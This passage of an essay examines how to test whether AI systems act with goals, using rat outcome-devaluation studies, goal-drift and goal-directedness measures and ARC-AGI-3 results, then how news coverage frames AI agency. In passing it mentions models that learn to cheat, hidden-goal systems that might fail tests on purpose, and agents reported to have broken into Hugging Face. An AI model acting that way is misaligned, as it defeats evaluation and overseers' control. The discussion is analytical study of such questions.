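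A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so these rats have been just as ill but have no reason to dislike the pellets. If the first group presses less than the control group, it was pressing for the pellets. If both groups press equally often, the pressing was a habit.

Rats can act out of habit or in pursuit of a goal, depending on their training. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, some rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a tone sounded, and about half of the tones brought no pellets. After 66 sessions and more than a thousand rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. When every tone brought a pellet, rats formed a habit and kept pressing for food they would have refused to eat. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the result is predictable. He also reports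 that a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again.

The test therefore classifies a behaviour after a particular kind of training, and the same animal may pass on one day and fail on another. An LLM might likewise keep track of results on an unfamiliar job but act out of habit in a routine it has practised heavily during reinforcement learning.

### A museum's photographs

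An experimenter could adapt the test by asking an agent system to prepare 100 photographs for a museum's website and printed catalogue. For each photograph, the system makes a small copy for the website and a large one for the printer. After 40 photographs, the museum announces in its news file, which the system reads between batches, that this year's catalogue will contain only drawings. The large copies no longer serve any purpose, but nobody tells the system to stop making them, and the command for making them still works.

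In the control runs, a note of the same length from the same office announces that the catalogue has a new editor. The experimenter counts the copies that the system makes of the remaining 60 photographs and calculates an index. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* uses this one for rats that have two levers and two rewards:

index = (V − D) / (V + D)

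V is the number of actions that serve the outcome that still has value, and D is the number that serve the outcome that has lost its value. The index is 0 if the system takes both kinds of action equally often and 1 if it stops taking the second kind completely. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Runs | Small copies (V) | Large copies (D) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: new editor | 57 | 56 | 0.01 |
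| Only drawings: the system tracks the outcome | 57 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Only drawings: the system continues its routine | 57 | 54 | 0.03 |
| Only drawings: the news disrupts all its work | 20 | 19 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the large and small copies have both fallen by two thirds, so an experimenter who counted only the large copies would mistake the drop for success. Researchers who devalue a food by letting mice eat their fill of it face the same problem, because a full mouse may press less for anything. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* therefore compares mice when they are full of the reward with the same mice when they are full of ordinary grain.

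The experimenter should also make the website copies useless in half of the runs, in case the model just tends to skip large files. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* takes a similar precaution by testing every mouse in both conditions and varying the order. In that study, mice with limited training pressed less when they had just drunk as much of the reward as they wanted.

A note that read "stop making large copies" would ruin the test, because a system that had only learned how such exchanges usually go would stop too. A determined sceptic can raise the same objection to the note on drawings, since the training data include many examples of people dropping pointless work. The best reply is to use many jobs and many indirect notes, rather than one note repeated 500 times, so that the useless actions have nothing in common except being useless.

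Blocking the usual route to a goal is a weaker test of agency than it seems. If the program for making small copies fails, a system whose goal is to have the copies will look for another program. But so will a system trained on thousands of transcripts in which a programmer gets an error and tries something else. To tell them apart, the experimenter could arrange that in half of the runs the small copies already exist when the program fails. The error message is the same in those runs, but a workaround is unnecessary. A system that responds only to the error will still look for one.

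### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of intervention to define agents as systems that would change how they behave if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost.

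In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap. A mouse that goes right out of habit will keep going right. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left in order to slide right, once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice.

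A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change. But Butlin would count the finished program as an agent too.

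An LLM is an awkward case because it can adapt to the text in its input while its weights stay the same. An experimenter could test this by swapping the effects of two tools, so that the command for archiving a file deletes it and the command for deleting a file archives it. A system that adapts to the results in its transcript would soon switch the commands, and the experimenter could count how many files it deleted by mistake before then.

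### 0.37 out of 0.69

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does.

The tester first names a decision, an outcome and a utility U, which says how good each outcome is. The next step is to work out how a system pursuing that utility would choose if it sometimes made mistakes:

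P(action) = e^(β × U(action)) / (the sum of e^(β × U) over all the actions)

When β is zero, the choice is random, and the larger β is, the more reliably the system picks the best action. The tester uses the β that best fits the observed choices. For a single decision among n actions, the score is then

score = the average of [ln P(chosen action) − ln(1/n)]

Suppose there are two actions, one of which gets the cheese (U = 1) while the other misses it (U = −1), and a mouse chooses the better one 90% of the time. The best fit is β = 1.10, which also predicts 90%. The score is

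0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37

Scores are in nats because the measure uses natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that is always right scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The score measures evidence. For example, if a mouse gets nine out of ten choices right, that record is about 40 times as probable for a mouse that is right 90% of the time as for one that chooses at random. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

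A thermostat also gets a high score, because it always takes whichever of its two actions, on or off, moves the room towards the set temperature. The score measures how much better the goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, so it can't show whether the goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour better than a simple mechanical rule, such as "the switch closes when it is cold".

The result also depends heavily on what the tester chooses to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness scores the maximum if its own actions count as the outcome. An LLM that always picked the most probable token would score perfectly on the "goal" of writing exactly what it wrote. The score may be misleadingly low if the tester overlooks the outcome the system is pursuing. The tester can't calculate the score from a log of past behaviour alone, because they must be able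 to try other ways of behaving in the same environment. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioural measures struggle when goals are vague or several agents interact.

In the museum job, the goals "make two copies of everything" and "give the website and the catalogue what they need" predict the same actions for the first 40 photographs, so no score based on those actions could distinguish them. They predict different actions only after the note about the drawings. MacDermott and colleagues similarly expect that interventions like Kenton's could separate a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its actions.

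### Changing the goal of a fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four LLMs in charge of a simulated investment fund. The lasting goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies the fund owned, but the model had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund met a set target. The model then had to notice that the first phase was over, sell the polluting companies and buy cleaner ones. As a control, the same model ran a fund with the emissions goal from the start.

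The researchers scored drift as the difference between the two runs. If the model put 80% of its budget into clean companies in the control run and 60% after the switch, the score was 0.2. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Across the models, failing to sell the old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

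To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They also kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own earlier replies and actions with random text. The models drifted more when the transcript contained more of this text. So the weaker models were probably repeating what the transcript showed them doing, as we would expect from pattern completion and from a rat with a habit. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

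*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models with the two goals swapped. After the switch, most of them correctly identified the new goal but failed to stick to it. After 32 rounds on the first goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting within ten rounds. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are more useful as a guide to running the test than as evidence of what current systems would do.

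Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to outcome devaluation in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, navigate a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This isn't quite a test of a reward that lost its value, because the key had never been useful in those runs. Still, the model was mostly following the goal and partly following an old association.

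The same researchers read a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the model's map, so counting wrong moves alone would have understated how goal-directed the model was. But editing the activity didn't reliably change the model's moves, so this is weaker evidence than Yalon and colleagues' belief experiments.

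### Does a model use what it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate competence from performance by testing each skill alone and then as part of a larger task:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm given how well it measures, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

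Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on each task. All of them measured the blocks less often when measuring was only a step towards something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

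A low score shows that a model had an ability and didn't use it, perhaps because nothing was guiding it towards the tallest tower, or because something else was guiding it too. For example, developers may also train models to keep their answers short. A high score can also be misleading. In a related test that counted measurements, weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block repeatedly, which the count alone could not distinguish from diligence.

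### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built a harder test of adaptation, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but has to work out the rules, including what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything that resembled an existing game. They also checked that random play almost never succeeds beyond the easy first level.

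The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. A system that tries everything until something works will score close to zero, even if it finishes the level.

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's results page, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

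| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness suited to OpenAI's models | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.09% |
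| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 100.00% |

With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the second also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The ability therefore belongs to the agent system at least as much as to the network.

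These results are much better evidence of agency than an ordinary benchmark score. The same key does different things in different games, and the system adjusts its behaviour to what the key does, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. A system that only recalled and blended familiar games should do badly. Astra also kept track of the situation in its notes. In one, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. An experimenter could change the coordinates in such a note and see whether Astra then moved as if the player were at the false position.

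ARC-AGI-3 is a weaker test of whether a system has goals. The standard prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning, but it doesn't have to decide whether to try. No game makes winning pointless halfway through, the way the museum's note makes the large copies pointless. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

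### What can spoil a test

The most familiar threat is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. The earlier ARC puzzles represented colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention the benchmark or the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

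Keeping the test questions secret helps only if they differ enough from the public ones. Otherwise, a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore kept 110 of the new games private and made them unlike the 25 public ones.

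People can also build the answer to a test into the harness. On a version of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers' intelligence probably accounts for most of the 97.1% score.

Practice on similar games isn't always a fault, since people who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. The important question is how far the practice carries over, and *DiG-bench* (2026) offers one way to check. It includes five games that follow the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. The purpose was to see how much of the difficulty lay in spatial reasoning, but the same change would also expose a system that had only practised on coloured squares.

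Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues mention that a system with hidden goals might behave well, or fail on purpose, to serve those goals. In the museum experiment, a more ordinary problem is more likely. The model may recognise a staged puzzle, look for the trick, and so read the news file more carefully than it would at work. The experimenter can run the same job with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results, or plant the note in a long day of genuine work.

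Asking the system what it wants is the easiest test and one of the worst, because an LLM can copy the many statements people make about their goals in its training data. Arike and colleagues chose share trading partly so that they could measure actions instead. When they also asked the models to state their goals, the answers matched the trading fairly well, and the models that drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal. But the newer models tested in *Inherited Goal Drift* named the right goal and still didn't follow it.

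A test can also demand more than people can manage. Rats acting from habit fail outcome devaluation, and people act from habit too, as when a commuter drives to their old office. The foundation's claim that humans can solve all of its games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. One person who tried all 135 would probably fail some of them. The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who didn't finish that level.

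An experimenter could avoid this mistake in the museum test by hiring clerks, giving them the same photographs and slipping them the same note. If a third of the clerks kept making large copies, it would be unreasonable to deny that a system is an agent just because it sometimes did the same.

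## How does news reporting describe AI agency, and does its wording change what readers believe?

Most people know about AI agents from using chatbots and from the news, where reporters have to choose verbs for what the systems do. Critics say the wrong verbs mislead the public, and researchers can test this claim.

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the *Washington Post* published an article by Nitasha Tiku about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. Lemoine had been checking whether LaMDA, the company's unreleased conversational language model, produced hate speech. After months of talking to it, he decided it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. In a transcript he edited and published, LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, put him on leave, and dismissed him in July.

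Tiku tried LaMDA herself and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It answered that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. His explanation weakens his own case, because if LaMDA's answers depended on how Tiku treated it, it may have presented itself as a person to him only because he treated it like one.

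Lemoine knew he was talking to a computer program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people who know this may still respond to a program as if it had a mind. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, whose users credited it with understanding on little evidence.

### From "sentient" to "rogue"

Lemoine's claim was about LaMDA's feelings, but the best-known AI stories of 2026 are about what agents did, and they commonly use the word "rogue". *Fortune* ran a headline in October about "four more rogue AI incidents" at OpenAI. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli writes that she has lost count of the stories about agents "going rogue".

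Higgins objected that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did go beyond their instructions, but people disagree about whether they decided to do so independently, and a headline is too short to explain the disagreement.

*A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, by the American privacy group EPIC, suggests why news outlets imply that AI acts intentionally. Frightening headlines attract readers, and some journalists may not know that the wording is inaccurate. Others may unconsciously repeat the way developers talk about their products.

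In a *New York Times* opinion piece, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) also traces the language to AI research. Anthropic's researchers had compared models that learn to cheat with Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to act that way. Weatherby accepts some human comparisons. He says his dog loves him, and he calls a chatbot "you". But he thinks talk of models as evildoers has spread into headlines and policy proposals and lies behind much of the current fear of AI.

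### Why one count is 0.8% and another is 88%

Researchers who have measured how often the news describes AI in human terms report very different figures, mostly because they counted different things.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) draws on 18,032 English-language articles about artificial intelligence that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about LLMs. In 742 of the LLM articles, the writer presented an LLM as an agent by making it the grammatical subject of a sentence that described it doing something. In 144, the writer also described the LLM as having a mind, using words that appear in a published dictionary of mental terms. For example, "ChatGPT costs $20 a month" has an LLM as its subject but is not agentic, "ChatGPT wrote the essay" is agentic, and "ChatGPT thinks the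 essay is good" is mentalistic.

The 144 mentalistic articles make up 19% of the agentic articles, 8.8% of the LLM articles and 0.8% of the whole collection. A writer could make mentalistic wording seem fairly common or almost unknown by choosing which percentage to report.

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) found some form of anthropomorphic description, meaning wording that gives human capacities or traits to AI, in 88% of news articles. They also found it in 74% of the abstracts of long papers from one year of ACL, a leading research conference on language technology, so it was not much more common in the news than in these abstracts. In abstracts from earlier years, the degree of anthropomorphism had risen over time at every conference and journal they examined.

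| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shardlow and colleagues | Any anthropomorphic description | News articles | 88% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | Any anthropomorphic description | Research abstracts | 74% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | An LLM presented as an agent | LLM articles | 45.5% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | An LLM presented as an agent with a mind | LLM articles | 8.8% |
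| Nguyen and Wischnewski | An LLM presented as an agent with a mind | All AI articles | 0.8% |

Counting articles rather than sentences can also make rare wording look common. Suppose that 5% of sentences about AI contain a human term, independently of one another. An article with 10 such sentences then has a 40% chance of containing at least one human term (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and an article with 40 has an 87% chance. So 88% of articles could contain some anthropomorphic wording even if about 19 in 20 sentences about AI contained none. For the same reason, Shardlow's figure is compatible with that of Aune and colleagues (2025), who looked specifically for mental verbs and found them rare.

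The cases a study finds also depend on how it searches. *When Algorithms 'Think'*, a thesis on AI news, compared two methods. One program analysed the grammar of 50,900 sentences to find those that presented an AI system as the one acting. The other, AnthroScore, estimates from the rest of the sentence whether a human pronoun would fit in place of the system's name. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, it picked up subtler and more metaphorical cases. For example, a search for active subjects would miss "engineers taught the model good manners", because the model isn't the one acting. AnthroScore might catch it, because "engineers taught him good manners" sounds natural.

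Active subjects deserve attention because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the grammatical role that normally belongs to a speaker who means something. But we also say that storms destroy piers and keys open doors, without implying that either has intentions. An agentic sentence about an LLM may also be true in Russell and Norvig's undemanding sense of "agent", whereas one that attributes mental states to it needs the kind of evidence that researchers still dispute.

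Counting words doesn't show why writers use them. Live Science, for example, used "rogue" to reject the description in its headline *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that some of the human terms applied to LLMs repeated companies' claims, some were ordinary shorthand, and some were hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6% of the sentences with an LLM as subject contained a negation that denied it agency. Mentalistic wording was more common in the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP than elsewhere, but its frequency did not differ significantly between regions of the world. Nguyen and Wischnewski detected no wording that attributed feelings to an LLM, although their study period included the summer when Lemoine became famous.

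All these studies predate the "rogue" headlines of 2026, so they can't show whether the Hugging Face attack changed how reporters write.

### The same articles in two wordings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording affects readers. They collected 900 responses from English speakers in the United States. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and answered questions again. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

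Some participants read about LLMs and others about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. For each topic, the researchers started with neutral explainers, so that readers would not be reacting to praise or alarm. They edited these into two versions with the same content, one describing the systems in human terms and the other in plain terms. In the human version of one article, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". In another article, recommendation systems are "smart engines" in the human version and "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use in the plain one.

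A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's answers.

The questions covered who is to blame when an AI system does harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will match or replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Together they gave 13 measures. For each one, the researchers calculated

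effect = (change after the human wording) − (change after the plain wording)

For example, if agreement with a statement rose by 0.3 points in one group and 0.2 in the other, the effect of the wording would be 0.1 points. The subtraction removes any change that came from reading about AI or answering a second set of questions.

They weighed the results using Bayes factors, likelihood ratios that here compare a meaningful effect of the wording with no effect. This suits the question better than an ordinary significance test, which can't provide evidence that the wording has no effect, even when it fails to find one.

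With the two topics combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other, on whether AI will become as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. For LLMs alone, seven measures favoured no effect and five were inconclusive. The measure about teachers gave weak evidence that the wording mattered, but with 13 measures, one weak result could easily be due to chance.

After reading the articles about danger, people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and lost confidence in safety testing (with a Bayes factor of about 37). The content of an article seems to matter more than its verbs, at least in the short term.

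Participants also described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read about danger used more human terms the second time. For the LLM articles, human or plain wording made no difference, with a Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no difference. If readers pick up human terms for AI from news reports, alarming stories may contribute more to this than occasional words like "thinks".

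The results are more convincing for some questions than for others. A text can clearly change people's opinion of AI's effect on society, so it is informative that the human wording didn't. On loss of control, even the articles about catastrophe had no clear effect, so it is less informative that changing a few verbs had none. The drop in confidence in safety testing is also less certain than it looks. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have led to gloomier answers regardless of the reading. This would not affect the comparison between the two wordings, since both groups answered the same questions.

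### What one reading session cannot show

Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task. People who follow the news may read several times a week, for years, that AI "thinks" and "wants", and an effect too small to detect in one session could build up. The experiment couldn't compare them with people who had never seen AI described this way, because everyone who took part in 2026 had presumably seen such descriptions many times. Hou and colleagues also note that a small effect could matter if it reaches a very large audience.

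The participants read more carefully than most people read the news, since they had to pass a test on each article. Many people see a headline and never open the article that qualifies it. A headline about rogue agents combines human wording with an alarming event. The experiment was designed to separate the two, so it can't show their combined effect.

None of the questions were about whether AI systems think, want things or pursue goals, which is the most important gap for the dispute about agency. A reader might finish the human version newly convinced that chatbots have desires and still give the same answers about doctors, teachers and safety testing. The experiment is good evidence that wording doesn't quickly change people's opinions of AI policy and AI's usefulness, but much weaker evidence about whether calling a system an agent makes people believe it is one.

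Such a belief would probably affect how people assign blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reports three studies of wrongdoing involving an AI system. People who perceived a mind in the AI were more likely to blame it, including in two studies that manipulated how much of a mind it seemed to have. Joo and Hou can both be right, because perceiving a mind may increase blame even if changing a few words in an explainer doesn't make anyone perceive one.

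*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* is harder to reconcile with the null result. Participants read how an AI system had helped to create a work of art, and divided the responsibility among those involved. They differed widely in how human they thought the system was. In a further experiment, describing the AI as a tool or as an agent changed both how human it seemed and how people divided responsibility. The research dates from 2020, when few people had used a similar system. Descriptions may have more influence on people without that experience, but nobody has tested this explanation by giving both sets of materials to new and experienced users.

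### What the polls asked instead

To estimate how many readers such wording could have misled, it would help to know how many people think AI has thoughts or goals. But the large American polls of 2026 mostly asked about related matters, such as what people fear from AI and what they use it for.

The closest evidence is an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 US adult citizens from late May, reported in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026). Three quarters said that AI is incapable of making ethical decisions. They denied it something close to the moral agency that List requires for responsibility. But many people think that sharks have goals and no conscience, and someone could think the same of an AI system.

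*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a survey from the same month, which found that 22% of LLM users had felt manipulated by a chatbot. Some may think the chatbot meant to manipulate them. Others may blame the company that designed it, just as a shopper can feel manipulated by a supermarket's layout. The survey also found that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. As more people use chatbots, less of what the public knows about them comes from the news.

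Fear of AI is also a poor measure of belief in its agency. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and fear of misuse does not require a belief that AI wants anything. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) reports a February survey that asked what technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots were named by 29% and robots or science fiction by 8%, so most people do not think first of the rogue machines in films.

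None of these answers shows what percentage of people think AI has goals. A poll could get closer by describing one event, such as an agent deleting a file, and asking whether the system, its maker, or nobody meant it to happen. The answers would probably vary a good deal. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, cite an experiment in which some people thought of a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

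### Do not think, feel, want or understand

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow. Its first guidance on covering AI, in August 2023, told journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, and not to call them "he" or "she". Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, explains that this is partly because the people who build these systems have biases and aims of their own. The guidance also told reporters to beware of far-fetched claims from developers, and to explain who makes money from a tool and whom it might harm.

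AP does accept the word "agent". The May 2026 edition of its stylebook added an entry for "AI agent", which *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) summarises as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. This is close to the meaning of "agent" in law and economics, and it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or desires.

On September 23, 2026, the stylebook's account on X posted a blunter version of the old advice: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reports that several people who work for AI companies objected.

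Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, reasonably objected to AP's certainty, doubting that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". AP also gave all four verbs the same flat denial, although they raise different questions. Whether a system feels anything depends on whether it is conscious, which researchers don't know how to test. Whether it understands or wants anything depends partly on internal states that researchers can measure, and they have better evidence of states that work like beliefs than of states that work like desires.

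Henry Shevlin, a philosopher and AI ethicist at Google DeepMind, argued that people use mental words all the time "without literal commitment". An AP film review could say that Optimus Prime, the robot hero of the *Transformers* films, mourns and loves, so he asked why readers need protecting from "the computer understands". Hou's results give him some support, because they fit the idea that readers treat such words as shorthand, but they fit equally well if readers had made up their minds long before. The comparison with Optimus Prime also has a weakness. Viewers know that the robot's grief is fictional, whereas people who read that an AI system wanted to escape disagree about whether the verb is literal.

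Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went furthest, arguing that AI systems clearly think and understand. He said a definition of "think" must be faulty if it excludes something that can solve a famous open problem in mathematics by itself. This is a strong argument about intelligence, but it doesn't extend to "feel" or "want", and Ball did not claim that it did. A sceptic could also keep a narrower definition of thinking without being wrong about what the systems have proved.

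All three men work for companies that benefit when people believe their products think. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, as AP recommends for anything developers say about their tools, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

Columbia Journalism Review took AP's side. Navaroli's main concern is accountability. She argues that companies hide the flaws people designed into their software when they present it as human, and that journalists who borrow the language add to the problem. She also compares the rogue agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". The story makes the dramatic language look silly, but it is an odd argument against agency, because by her own account the child had good pattern-recognition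 skills "and a ton of motivation". A child who works out a password in order to play a game is acting on a belief and a desire.

AP's advice could be sound even if its factual claim is too strong. Careful reporters write that a minister "said she was confident" rather than that she "was confident" because they heard her words but can't observe her confidence, and they can do this without denying that ministers have mental states.

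### Who gets quoted and who gets blamed

The headline of Landymore's article avoids human wording for machines, as AP advises, but would still mislead a reader who saw only the headline. It announces a "meltdown" over the news that AIs "Don't Have Feelings", yet none of the three critics quoted in the article claimed that AIs have feelings. They were talking about thinking and understanding, and about how confident a style guide should be.

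A newspaper can also shape beliefs about AI through what it takes for granted. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that the newspapers did more than hype AI, reporting conflicts among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and comparing AI to nuclear weapons and climate change. But the newspapers tended to assume that AI's impact was unavoidable, even if its direction was uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology. A sentence such as "AI will transform every office" has no mental verb, but it leaves out the managers who will decide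 whether to buy the technology.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading US dailies and found that their AI coverage was generally cautious and paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Quoting them may not be the cause, because a product launch tends to produce both a positive story and a quotation from the company.

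Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* attributed responsibility for generative AI's ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. Timaite and Castelle worry that responsibility could shift from companies to software. They argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then fall on an opaque neural network. Joo's results make this plausible, and Joo also warns that AI could become a scapegoat.

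One result of the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that the shift isn't automatic. The plain version of the articles on recommendation systems removed human terms and named companies as the ones using the systems to influence what people buy and watch. Its readers assigned developers about as much responsibility for harm as readers of the version with human terms did. However, these were explainers in which nothing had gone wrong, and naming the company might matter more in a report of a break-in.

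A sentence can describe AI in human terms and still make the company's responsibility clear. "OpenAI's agents decided to break into Hugging Face after the company relaxed its safeguards and left its monitoring software off" contains a mental verb, so any of the corpus studies might have counted it as anthropomorphic. None of them would have counted "A security incident affected Hugging Face in July," which doesn't identify who was responsible.

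## How should a writer weigh the conflicting evidence?

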